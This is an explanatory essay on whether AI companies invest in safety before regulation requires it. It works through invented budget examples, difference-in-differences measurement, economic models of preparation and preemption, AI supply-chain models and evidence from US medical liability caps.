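# Whether AI companies invest in safety before the law requires it

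## What it means to invest before a mandate

A firm invests in safety when it commits money, staff or computing power, or accepts delay, to reduce harm. A mandate is a binding legal duty, not a promise, a guideline or a threat of law. Some firms invest in safety before any mandate exists, and others only when a mandate binds them. Which is more common, and why, matters to anyone writing a law.

This question currently matters for companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework during 2025, which is a policy on which model capabilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do when they appear. When the *Report* came out in February 2026, most such measures were still voluntary, though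 a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of them into law. Major legislation takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best models improve from month to month. Companies that prepare for laws they expect give the public some protection during those years, when it would otherwise have little until the law binds, and perhaps for a while after that.

There is little public information about spending on AI safety. Researchers know more about data security, where they have studied how firms react to new laws for two decades.

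### Four reasons to spend

A firm can spend early for reasons unrelated to the law, or in the hope that there will never be one, so classifying its spending as before or after a mandate doesn't explain why it spent. Tarn, an invented company that stores medical records for clinics, spent $10 million on security in 2020. A legislator introduces a data security bill in January 2021. The legislature enacts it in January 2023, companies must comply from 1 January 2025, and the regulator brings its first case in 2026. Compliance costs a company of Tarn's size $20 million a year. Here are four versions of Tarn's budget, in millions of dollars.

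| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spends anyway | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Prepares for the law | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tries to prevent the law | 10 | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Waits until the law binds | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the scenario where Tarn would spend anyway, clinics are asking it for better protection, and it has a reputation to lose and its own systems to defend. Its budget rises by $2 million a year whatever the legislature does, and by 2025 it already covers what the law requires. AI companies may have similar motives. A Fortune profile of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a section headed "Safety leads to sales" that discusses the company's research on getting models to follow human intentions.

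In the scenario where Tarn prepares, it leaves its budget alone while the bill might still fail, then hires and rebuilds once the legislature has voted. By 2024 it spends the full $20 million, a year before anyone can require it to. This is an anticipation effect, a change in behaviour that happens before a law binds because people expect it to. Malani and Reif (2010), in *Accounting for Anticipation Effects*, consider such an effect plausible when people look ahead, can find out about the coming rule and gain something by acting early. Tarn might gain by avoiding a rush to hire security engineers in the last months of 2024.

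Preemption is voluntary restraint meant to make a law less likely or weaker. If Tarn attempts this, it spends the extra money in 2021 and 2022, while legislators are still deciding, and makes sure they notice. Once the law passes, Tarn no longer has that reason to spend extra. The table shows the budget dropping straight back to $10 million, which exaggerates the fall because few firms would dismiss everyone they had just hired, but the motive does imply that spending would fall.

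Last, if Tarn waits, its change is a compliance response, meaning one made after a law becomes binding and because of it. A bolder firm might even wait until 2026 to see whether the regulator is serious about enforcement. The most profitable choice depends on how likely the bill is to pass and how much it would cost to rush to comply later, and economists have built formal models of that choice.

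Real budgets mix these motives, and one engineer hired in 2022 may serve all of them. Preparation and preemption are especially hard to tell apart while a bill is pending. If the preparing Tarn had started in 2021 with an extra $5 million, it would have looked the same as the preempting Tarn until the vote. After the vote, a firm that spent money to prepare tends to keep spending it if the law passes, while a firm that spent money to stop the law may cut that spending if the bill dies.

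### Four dates

Each date on Tarn's calendar changes something different for the firm. The first proposal makes a duty conceivable. Enactment, when a law gets final approval, makes the duty nearly certain and fixes its wording. The duty binds the firm from the effective date. The first enforcement shows the consequences of ignoring it.

The gaps between these dates can be long. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, but as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, the European Commission's powers to request information, get access to models or order recalls began only on 2 August 2026. A company that changed its practices in March 2026 would have acted after the rules took effect but before the Commission could use these powers, so whether it acted early depends on which date is used.

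The simplest way to measure a law's effect is to compare average spending before and after the effective date, but on Tarn's figures this gives misleading results. If Tarn waits for the law, it averages $10 million up to 2024 and $20 million afterwards, and the $10 million rise correctly measures the law's effect. If Tarn prepares, its early hiring raises the earlier average to $13 million, so the measured rise is only $7 million. If Tarn would have spent the money anyway, its average goes from $14 million to $22 million, a rise of $8 million. The measured effect is therefore larger for a firm that ignored the law than for one that reorganised because of it. A researcher who compared only 2024 with 2025 would find no reaction at all from the Tarn that prepared.

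Malani and Reif point out that an ordinary before-and-after comparison not only misses early action but subtracts it from the law's estimated effect, because the early change raises the starting level. In their study of medical liability, the supply of doctors in American states grew well before those states capped punitive damages, a reform that newspapers and malpractice insurers had signalled years ahead.

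Acting before a law takes effect can also increase the harm the law is meant to prevent. Malani and Reif cite landowners who expected the Endangered Species Act to restrict building and cleared forest on their land before it came into force. A comparison starting at the effective date would miss that damage and make the law look better than it was.

### Comparing firms with and without a law

The case in which Tarn needed no law raises a separate problem, because spending may be rising everywhere. Researchers usually deal with this through difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in firms subject to a law with the change in firms that are not. Suppose one state passes a law on the same timeline as in the Tarn example and a neighbouring state passes none. These are the average security budgets of firms in each state, again invented and in millions of dollars.

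| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| State without it | 8 | 10 | 11 |

Between 2022 and 2025 budgets rose by 8 in the state with the law and by 3 next door. The 3 stands in for what would have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the law is

(18 − 10) − (11 − 8) = 5.

The two groups can start at different levels, as long as the outcome would have changed by the same amount in both without the law. Abadie, Angrist and colleagues (2025) call this assumption parallel trends in *Harvesting Differences-in-Differences and Event-Study Evidence*. Nobody can directly observe how the outcome would have changed without the law in the state that passed it.

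If the comparison starts in 2024, the last year before the duty binds, the estimated effect becomes (18 − 17) − (11 − 10) = 0. The firms and their budgets are the same, but the law now appears to have had no effect because by 2024 the firms had already done nearly everything it would require.

That zero could be the correct figure for what the binding date added. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud, 2025) separates the decision to adopt a policy from its implementation and treats the two as different causes. Its example is the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme. An earlier study had found signs that insurers in Pennsylvania changed their premiums before the federal government approved that state's expansion. In the invented example, if a court had struck down the law on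 the last day of 2024 and firms had still spent 18, then the binding date added nothing and the decision to legislate added 5. Much of the confusion over whether firms "respond to regulation" comes from measuring one of these effects and reporting it as the other.

A fuller version of the method, the event study, estimates the gap between the groups for each year before and after the law. Abadie and colleagues show how much a single average can miss, using American laws that let one spouse divorce without the other's consent. The single estimate is a fall of 0.22 divorces a year per thousand people, too small to distinguish from zero. The yearly estimates show that divorces were around 0.3 per thousand higher than they would otherwise have been for about seven years, and eventually settled roughly 0.4 lower.

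The years before the law matter most for studying early action. If a gap between the two groups opens in those years, it may reflect anticipation, or it may mean the groups were never on parallel paths. Telling these apart requires statistical work beyond the basic method.

One common way to deal with anticipation is to drop the data from just before the law takes effect. *Bounds for Treatment Effects in the Presence of Anticipatory Behavior* (2021) explains the reasoning, which is that anticipation happens only within a fixed period before the policy starts. That may be true for a rule with six months' notice, but it is much harder to believe for a bill that legislators have debated for four years.

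The comparison group can also distort the estimate. If firms in the neighbouring state expect their own legislature to copy the law and so spend 13 in 2025 instead of 11, the estimate falls from 5 to 3, even though the law has influenced more firms.

### What counts at an AI company

All of this assumes a yearly spending figure, which rarely exists for AI safety. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can choose to follow to meet the general-purpose AI rules, gives a usable list of what such a figure would include. According to the text reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that sign must ensure that the people responsible for the most serious risks get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. They must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they cannot judge its risks acceptable.

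Holding back a model is a cost, as a salary is. Bengio and colleagues note that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Safety investment therefore includes the pay of people who test models for dangerous capabilities, computing time for experiments on keeping models under control, work to protect models from theft, and a two-month delay for more testing. A published safety framework does not count by itself, though carrying it out may well cost something.

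Some spending is hard to classify. Work that stops a model from inventing facts makes it safer and also easier to sell. For the question of whether a firm invests in safety before the law requires it, such work counts as something the firm would do anyway, unless its pace changes once a law looks likely.

Of a company's safety investments, its documents are the easiest for outsiders to see. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on AI risk, compared several companies' published frameworks with the Code's measures, including the one on resources. Such a comparison shows what companies have committed to do, but not how much they spend.

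*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses the volume of publications to estimate each company's safety share. This is a reasonable proxy for open research but a weak one for total effort, because companies choose what to publish, and a security team or an abandoned release produces no papers.

The only figures for computing power are outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, divides the research computing of OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, into final training runs and everything else, which would include safety experiments. It finds that the final runs take a small share. Delay is even harder to observe, because release dates are public but the date a model was ready usually is not.

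Regulators will know more than the public. For each model, companies that sign the Code give the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, a report that includes the resources their internal testers had. They publish summaries of these reports "as necessary".

A company probably chooses what to say about its safety costs according to its audience. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its first public share sale, describes a public benefit corporation that must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with its mission of developing AI responsibly. That duty does not specify how much the company must spend on safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the company plays down its willingness to accept real costs for safety. Investors like to hear that safety costs little, while legislators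 weighing a bill are more impressed by a company that says it spends a great deal.

### Why data security is the comparison

Data security has much the same structure. When a company loses its customers' records, the customers bear part of the damage, so a company that considers only its own losses will tend to spend too little on security. Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap in AI, where developers don't bear the harm done to victims of fake intimate images. Companies mostly keep their security budgets private, as AI companies do with their safety budgets. Breach notification laws require a firm to tell affected people, and often officials, when personal data has been exposed. American states passed these laws in different years, so researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare firms already under a law with similar firms that were not yet under one.

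The comparison with data security is weaker in other ways. Data breaches can be dated and counted, while harm from an AI system is often hard to trace to any one design choice, and responsibility for it is spread across developers, application builders and users. A breach also hurts the company that suffers it, so firms may have more reason to invest in security than AI developers have to prevent harm to strangers.

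Thousands of firms hold personal data, but only a handful build frontier models. Because those few sell the same models across borders, a law in one large market can change the behaviour of nearly all of them and leave no unaffected group for comparison. A few frontier developers acting together might also talk a legislature out of a bill, which a company like Tarn could hardly expect to do by itself. Preemption is therefore a likelier motive for early safety spending in AI than in data security.

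## Economic models of early, late and preemptive investment

### What a firm spends for its own sake

One version of Tarn would have raised its security budget without any law. To ask how much such a firm should spend, economists usually start from the model of Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, which deals with one set of data at a time. Let v be the probability that someone breaches the data under present protection, and L the firm's loss if that happens, so that the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends a further sum z on protection, the probability falls to s(z, v). Each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before, and no amount of money brings it to zero. The firm's net gain is

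[v − s(z, v)]L − z,

which is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent. The gain is largest when the last dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb showed that for two broad families of s, the best z never exceeds vL/e, so a firm should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss, however exposed the data are. The limit can be derived for a simple case in which each dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same proportion, so that s = v·e^(−kz), where k measures how well the spending works. The last dollar saves one dollar when kvL·e^(−kz) = 1, which gives z = ln(kvL)/k. Dividing by vL and writing x for kvL, the best spending as a share of the expected loss is ln(x)/x, which peaks at 1/e when x equals e. The share is small when protection barely works, because each dollar prevents little loss, and also when protection works very well,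 because a little is enough.

According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a later account of the model for practitioners, the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov extended the result to many other forms of s, while Willemson and Hausken found cases where the ceiling fails. The paper's worked example, about a maker of household appliances, shows that the most exposed data need not get the most money. Among data sets that would each cost the firm $100 million to lose, one with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million and one with an 80% chance gets $3 million. The example assumes that protection works better where exposure is greater. Spending $3 million on the most exposed data cuts the expected loss from $80 million to $1.25 million, and a fourth million would save only about $600,000.

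L includes only the firm's own losses. In the same example, the best spending on a data set with a 40% chance of a breach is $3 million. If a breach also did $100 million of damage to customers, and the firm had to pay for it, the best spending would rise to $4 million. A liability shock, meaning a sudden change in what a firm expects to pay if it causes harm, would work this way in the model. Doubling the loss raises the best spending by only a third, because the firm makes the cheapest improvements first.

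The model does not include timing. The firm spends once, on losses it already faces, so the model can be used to determine how much a firm should spend but not whether it should start before a law requires it to.

### When it pays to prepare

Suppose a security measure would cost Tarn $10 million a year and save it $6 million a year in avoided losses. With no law in prospect, Tarn would turn it down because it would lose $4 million a year. But suppose a mandate may require the measure in two years, and waiting until then would add $12 million in rushed compliance costs. Starting now costs a net $8 million over the two years and saves the $12 million only if the mandate arrives. Starting early therefore pays when the probability of a mandate is above 8/12, or two thirds.

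Without the $6 million of savings, the measure would cost Tarn $20 million over the two years. That is more than rushing would cost, so Tarn would wait even if it were certain of the law. Firms therefore tend to prepare early with measures that nearly pay for themselves, and may leave costly ones that mostly protect other people until the last moment.

The notice period also affects when firms invest. If Tarn can avoid the rush by starting one year ahead, and the legislature votes a year before the law binds, Tarn does best to wait for the vote. It then spends $4 million knowing the law is coming and saves the $12 million for certain. A long notice period gives firms a reason to prepare after enactment, but it removes most of the reason to prepare while the bill is pending. A study that looked for an anticipation effect only during the debate would find none, even at a firm that later acted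 a full year before the law took effect.

### Spending to stop the law

Tarn might also act early because doing so makes the law less likely. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models this idea for polluting firms as a three-stage game. First, the firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers, who dislike pollution, then see these cuts and decide whether to pay the cost of organising. If they organise, they and the firms lobby against each other, and the balance of pressure determines how much more the government makes the firms cut. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods with the resulting controls in place.

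Firms can head off a law because consumers must spend time and money to get one passed. Firms can therefore offer somewhat less than the law would have required and still leave consumers as well off as if they had fought for it. How much firms must offer depends on the cost of organising. If the cost is very high, consumers never organise and firms need do nothing. As it falls, firms have to offer more. If it falls far enough, holding off consumers can become more expensive than fighting them, and firms may then stop acting voluntarily altogether. Maxwell and colleagues concluded that a government that pays for consumer advocates may cause firms to give up on voluntary restraint and leave both sides worse off.

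Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, reduced the bargain to one line. A campaign group must spend k to get a law proposed. The law would require a cut M, and it passes with probability p. If the industry has already cut V, the group gains M − V only if the law passes, so it campaigns when p(M − V) is greater than k. The industry can keep the group out of politics by choosing

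V = M − k/p.

For example, suppose the law would require a cut of 50 units, a campaign costs the group as much as a 5-unit cut is worth to it, and the industry's cost is the square of the number of units cut.

| Chance that a proposed law passes | Voluntary cut needed to stop the campaign | Cost of that cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing, as no one campaigns |
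| 15% | 16.7 | 278 | 375 | Preempts |
| 50% | 40 | 1,600 | 1,250 | Takes its chances |
| 90% | 44.4 | 1,975 | 2,250 | Preempts |

When a law has a 15% chance of passing, a small voluntary cut is enough to head it off. At 90%, the industry will very likely have to pay for a cut anyway, and acting first lets it make a slightly smaller one. In between, the group pushing for the law demands a large cut but may well lose, so the industry makes no voluntary cut. Lyon and Maxwell find that making a law more likely can either increase or reduce voluntary action, whereas economists and policymakers have usually held that a strong, credible threat encourages it.

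Lyon and Maxwell offered this as a reason why companies sometimes act when no law is near. In 2004, while the American government was rejecting mandatory limits on greenhouse gases, 28 large companies in the Chicago Climate Exchange had committed to cutting their emissions by 4% by 2006. The model also allows for the fact that firms are often unsure how much a campaign would cost their opponents. If the possible costs are close together, an industry may do enough to deter even the group that could campaign most cheaply, which is more than it would do if it knew the true cost.

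Suppose that acting early cuts the probability of the mandate by ten percentage points, and that the mandate would cost Tarn $40 million from the day it binds, in addition to any cost of rushing. Let p be the probability of the mandate if Tarn waits. Waiting then has an expected cost, in millions of dollars, of p × (40 + 12), or 52p. Acting early has an expected cost of 8 + 40(p − 0.1), or 40p + 4. Acting early is cheaper when 12p is more than 4, so the threshold for p falls from two thirds to one third.

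It is less clear whether the public gains. Maxwell and colleagues proved that consumers who accept a preemptive offer are better off than if the firms had done nothing and consumers had lobbied for a law. The proof assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's works. It compares preemption only with the law consumers would have won, and in the model that law already limits pollution less than would be best for society. Preemption can move pollution further from the best level and still leave consumers better off, because they avoid the cost of lobbying.

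### Testing preemption

Maxwell and colleagues tested the idea on 17 toxic chemicals that they described as unregulated, although federal emission limits already covered some of them, including benzene and mercury. A federal law had required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred chemicals since 1987, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first published the figures in June 1989. Releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers compared states over those years, using membership of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, as a measure of the threat of regulation in each state. Because pollution may itself influence who joins or where they live, they used the membership predicted from a state's education, voting and other characteristics. For each additional predicted member per thousand residents,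 releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower by about 5% of the average state's rate.

This fits the theory, but it fits other explanations too. People who join conservation groups may also complain to a factory's managers or avoid its products, which would lead factories to pollute less even without the threat of a law. Investors reacted as well. Maxwell and colleagues cite Hamilton, who found that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the first figures came out. They also cite Konar and Cohen, who found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their releases more than others in their industry.

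A second comparison bears more directly on the threat of regulation. In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut the same 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. From 1991 to 1994, releases of those chemicals fell by 42%, against 22% for the other chemicals in the inventory. Maxwell and colleagues think the programme may have signalled that federal limits were on the way. The 20-point gap is a rough difference-in-differences estimate, but the EPA did not pick the 17 chemicals at random, and their releases may already have been falling faster.

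The data also cannot distinguish preemption from preparation. In November 1990, partway through the years studied, Congress amended the Clean Air Act and listed the 17 chemicals as hazardous air pollutants. A company that cut its releases after that may have been preparing for the limits to follow, and one that cut them earlier may have been trying to prevent such a law or preparing for it early.

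The preemption model assumes that people push less for regulation when they see firms restrain themselves. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested this assumption in experiments that Malhotra described for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019). They told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes, then asked how much they supported public rules. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for stricter government regulation in all three groups, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. These were survey answers, and an official who says that a voluntary scheme is good enough may act differently under pressure from constituents. Still, the experiments can isolate the programmes' effect on support for regulation, which the pollution data cannot, because the researchers decided who heard about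 which programme.

If firms invest only to preempt a rule, they should do just enough to prevent it. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled this for two firms that compete for an investor's money and would rather reveal little about their prospects. A regulator can force full disclosure, but does so only if the investor would gain more than the rule costs to run. If full disclosure would be worth $100 million to investors and the rule would cost $30 million, the firms can avoid the rule by voluntarily providing $70 million of that benefit. The cheaper a rule is to run, the more firms must disclose to avoid it. The one exception is that when the investments are fairly safe, one firm may choose to disclose everything because this helps it attract money, and investors then do better than they would have done under the rule.

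Suijs and Wielhouwer give examples from finance of firms misjudging how much they must do to avoid regulation. In the early 1990s, American companies disclosed more about their environmental liabilities under pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not enough to prevent further rules in 1996. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the Commission, warned that hedge funds would have to regulate themselves or be regulated by the government. The funds did not become open enough to avoid government regulation, and the United States and Europe both legislated. Suijs and Wielhouwer also cite research on prices, including a study by Ellison and Wolfram of actions that drug companies took to head off possible price regulation.

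### Why firms hold back

Each firm pays for its own voluntary cuts in pollution, but the whole industry benefits if those cuts prevent a law. Maxwell and colleagues found that firms acting separately can't sustain the cut they would choose together, because any one of them would do better to skip its share and accept the law. They can sustain a smaller cut when each firm knows that dropping out would lead the public to organise, and when its share costs less than the resulting political fight would.

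Suppose Tarn is one of five similar firms, and all five must act to lower the mandate's probability by the full ten points. If Tarn acts alone and achieves a fifth of that effect, its early spending lowers the probability by two points, which is worth 0.02 × 40 = $0.8 million. The threshold goes back up from one third to 60%. In this example, most of the benefit of preemption disappears if the firms can't rely on one another to act.

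Maxwell and colleagues therefore argued that competition authorities should let firms coordinate on pollution limits. Their model doesn't settle whether preemption is easiest in an industry with only a few firms, such as frontier AI. Having more firms makes free-riding worse, but it also changes how hard each side lobbies, and so how much voluntary action it takes to stop a law. Maxwell and colleagues cite a study by Arora and Cason, which found that companies in less concentrated industries were more likely to join the EPA's programme for the 17 chemicals.

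Free-riding can also occur between identical firms. Suijs and Wielhouwer found that when regulation is cheap, two such firms may be able to prevent it only if one discloses more than the other. Because one firm then does better than the other, they may fail to agree on which will disclose more, and the regulator steps in. The finding also means that a regulator can sometimes get what it wants from a few market leaders without signing up the whole industry.

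A firm that moves first may also reveal that its compliance costs are low. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2014) considers firms that know their own compliance costs and regulators that don't, but that can decide how strictly to enforce a law on each firm. As Maxwell describes it in *Self-regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a low-cost firm has two options. It can do as little as everyone else, which does less to prevent the law but keeps the chance of flexible treatment if the law passes. Or it can make a substantial voluntary effort, which does more to prevent the law but shows the regulator that its costs are low, making it a natural target for strict enforcement if the law passes anyway. *When Does It Pay for Companies to Signal That They Are "Green?"* (Erb Institute, 2018) calls self-regulation a "double-edged sword" for this reason.

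In Tarn's case, suppose early action leads the regulator to demand a stricter version of the mandate, costing $50 million instead of $40 million. Acting early then costs 8 + 50(p − 0.1), or 50p + 3, while waiting still costs 52p. Since p can't exceed 1, waiting is always cheaper. A regulator that responds to early action with even a somewhat stricter mandate can therefore remove the incentive to act early.

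Other economists have modelled signalling with the opposite result. In their models, firms with high compliance costs act early to show the regulator that their costs are high and win lenient treatment if a law comes. If early action brought Tarn a lighter mandate costing $30 million, it would pay once the mandate's probability passed about 23%.

The two accounts differ over what a regulator learns when a firm acts early. If early action mainly shows that a measure is affordable, the regulator concludes that costs are low and tightens the rules. Early action can show high costs only if high-cost firms are more willing to take it, which requires that leniency be worth more to them than to lower-cost rivals who could copy them. The high-cost account has the unusual implication that a firm that won leniency may perform worse once regulation arrives, because it then has less to prove. Researchers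 could check this, and a firm that had been preparing for the law would have no such reason to get worse.

An AI company faces a similar choice whenever it publishes a new safety test. The test may persuade legislators that they can leave the matter to the industry. Legislators may also learn from it what the industry could afford to do, and use its text to write a future requirement.

### Measures a firm can withdraw

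Preemption also fails if the public expects a firm to go back on its word. Maxwell and colleagues assume that the voluntary cut is binding, for example because the firm has built it into its production equipment or has sold an environmental group the right to decide how it logs a forest. If the cut isn't binding, they note, it has no strategic effect. Lyon and Maxwell likewise treat the cut as a sunk investment that the firm can't reverse.

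Tarn's measure shows why. If the bill fails and Tarn can cancel the measure at any time, it will cancel, because continuing costs $10 million a year and saves $6 million, a net loss of $4 million. The measure will not reassure campaigners who foresee this while the bill is pending, so Tarn loses most of the benefit it hoped to get by adopting it.

Now suppose $7 million of the yearly $10 million is repayment for equipment Tarn has already bought and can't resell. Cancelling would save only the other $3 million and give up $6 million in avoided losses, so Tarn keeps the measure running after the bill fails. The total cost is the same in both cases, but here Tarn can get less of the money back.

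A continuing threat of legislation can partly substitute for a binding promise. If campaigners can easily revive the bill, Tarn has to weigh the $4 million a year it would save by dropping the measure against the risk of bringing the law back, and it may keep the measure for years. But the protection lasts only as long as someone is watching the firm, and groups that relaxed because the firm had acted may be slow to notice when it drops the measure.

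AI companies can easily withdraw much of their spending on safety. A company can move researchers and computing power to another project within weeks and edit a published policy in an afternoon. Some have already weakened their commitments. Security hardware and published research are harder to take back, so they give the public better evidence that a company's restraint will last.

### Who invests when one firm builds on another's model

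In the economic models discussed so far, the firm that spends on safety is also the one that a law would bind. In AI these are often different firms, because one company builds a general-purpose model and others adapt it for their customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a provider that builds the model and a specialist that adapts it for one purpose. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. The provider raises it from zero to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level, and the specialist then raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of its own addition. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies divide the revenue in a proportion they agreed on before either invested.

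If revenue equals the final level of safety and the two companies split it equally, each gets half of every extra unit, so each adds 0.25 and safety reaches 0.5. If the government requires the specialist's product to reach at least 0.49 but requires nothing of the provider, the provider can cut its investment to zero, because the specialist must then reach 0.49 alone and still makes a tiny profit by doing so. The last column shows a different policy, which sets a minimum for each company.

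| | No rule | Floor of 0.49 on the specialist only | Floor of 0.5 on the provider and 1 on the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety when the provider hands over the model | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

The floor on the specialist is below the level of safety that the companies reached without it, and safety falls to the floor. Before the rule, the provider would have lost profit by investing nothing. The specialist would still have added only 0.25, the product would have sold for less, and the provider's profit would have fallen to 0.125. Laufer and colleagues proved that, for any fixed split that gives both companies part of the revenue, some weak floor on the specialist alone lowers safety. The range of floors that lower safety is wider when the provider takes a larger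 share.

With floors on both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did with no rule. Each had been investing too little because it paid the full cost of its own effort but received half the reward. Promising each other to do more would not have solved this, because the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest this as a reason some companies openly call for regulation. This motive differs from preemption because the company spends less than it would like to until a law binds its partner.

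*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar supply chain but reaches different results. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost the agencies money but have no direct cost for the provider. The provider first pays for some safety training, then bargains with each agency over the access fee. The agencies then pay for further training of their own and compete for customers. Tsoy takes the formula for an agency's accident costs from Gordon and Loeb, who used it for the risk of a security breach.

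In this model the provider may invest less than would maximise the profits of the whole supply chain, because it recovers its spending only through fees, and each agency gives up only part of what a safer model is worth to it. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and its general training examples transfer so poorly that 100 are worth 10 of an agency's own. As long as the agencies still collect some data themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the examples that would be best for the supply chain. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to do more, but each negotiates alone. The agencies tend to overinvest by the same standard, because a safer chatbot takes customers from rivals.

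Tsoy does not find the backfiring effect that Laufer and colleagues do. In Tsoy's model, a weak rule on the agencies changes nothing, and a stricter one raises the agencies' investment without lowering the provider's. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' model, which uses simplified quadratic costs and does not directly represent competition and bargaining.

Two of these assumptions explain most of the difference between the models' results. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done, unless a rule forces it to make up a shortfall. The rule therefore lets the provider shift work onto the specialist. Tsoy's agencies each have a target level of safety and buy however much training they need to reach it. They already make up any shortfall, so a required minimum below their target gives the provider no new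 way to shift work onto them. The models also differ in the order of events. Laufer and colleagues fix the revenue split before anyone invests, so a provider that then does less keeps its share. In Tsoy's model, the provider invests first and bargains afterwards, and an agency that has to do more of the work will pay a lower fee.

Which assumptions are more realistic probably depends on the contract. A business that pays for access month by month can refuse to pay the old price for a less safe model, while one that signed a long revenue-sharing deal before the model existed has less room to object. Tsoy's results apply only to fairly ordinary errors that more training data can reduce, not to catastrophic risks. An agency has reason to pay to prevent accidents that would cost it money or reputation, but little reason to pay to protect strangers.

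In both models, companies know about the rule before they decide what to spend. If Laufer and colleagues are right, a provider that expects a weak rule on its customers could cut its safety work as soon as the rule looks certain, perhaps a year or more before it applies. This would be an anticipation effect that makes products less safe, similar to landowners clearing their forests early.

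## Evidence from liability changes

Models can show when it is worthwhile to act before a law takes effect, but people may not behave as predicted. Testing this requires a legal change that people could see coming and a record of what they did in the years before it. One of the few attempts to measure anticipation directly concerns American doctors' liability for harming patients.

### Doctors and punitive damages

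A patient who wins in court may receive punitive damages, a sum meant to punish outrageous misconduct, on top of compensation for the injury. Between the mid-1980s and 1998, 19 states capped these awards. A cap makes a state a cheaper place to practise, so it may attract doctors, and doctors who expect one may arrive before it passes. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, estimated how large that early response was. In their regression, today's behaviour depends on the present law and on the law that people expect:

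y(t) = λ₀d(t) + λ₁E[d(t+1)] + λ₂E[d(t+2)] + … + e(t)

Here y(t) is the behaviour in year t, such as the number of doctors in a state. The term d(t) is 1 if the law is in force that year and 0 if it isn't, E[d(t+1)] is the probability, as people judge it in year t, that the law will be in force the next year, and e(t) covers everything else. Each λ measures how strongly people respond to one of these terms. An ordinary before-and-after comparison keeps only λ₀d(t), which assumes that people don't respond to expected changes in the law.

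If everyone is sure that a permanent law is coming, its effect after adoption is λ₀ + λ₁ + λ₂ + …, where λ₀ is the response to the law being in force now, and λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the responses to expecting it to be in force one year from now, two years from now and so on. One year before adoption, the effect is λ₁ + λ₂ + …, and two years before, it is λ₂ + λ₃ + ….

Suppose a company spends 100 a year on security before anyone expects a law, 104 two years before the law, 106 in the year before it, and 110 in every year afterwards. The true effect after adoption is 10, the sum of λ₀ = 4, λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 4. If everyone knew the law would last only one year, spending in that year would rise by 4. A researcher whose data begin two years before the law sees only 104, 106 and 110. The average before the law is 105, so the measured effect is 5, half the true one. The researcher also misses the extra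 10 that the company spent before the law existed.

Nobody records what doctors expect, and a formula with endless terms can't be estimated. Malani and Reif tried two simplifications. One adds a separate effect for each of up to four years before a cap and assumes that doctors knew when it would come. The other assumes that each further year ahead counts for a fixed fraction θ of the year before it, so that the response to a law j years away is βθ^j. This year's number of doctors then depends on βd(t) + βθd(t+1) + βθ²d(t+2) and so on. Next year's number, multiplied by θ, is the same series without its first term. Subtracting one from the other leaves

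y(t) = θy(t+1) + βd(t) + error.

Next year's number of doctors now represents everything doctors expect about later years. The effect after adoption is β/(1 − θ), and each earlier year's effect is θ times the following year's. A chance jump in next year's number would also enter the error term, so Malani and Reif predicted that number from the numbers two or three years ahead.

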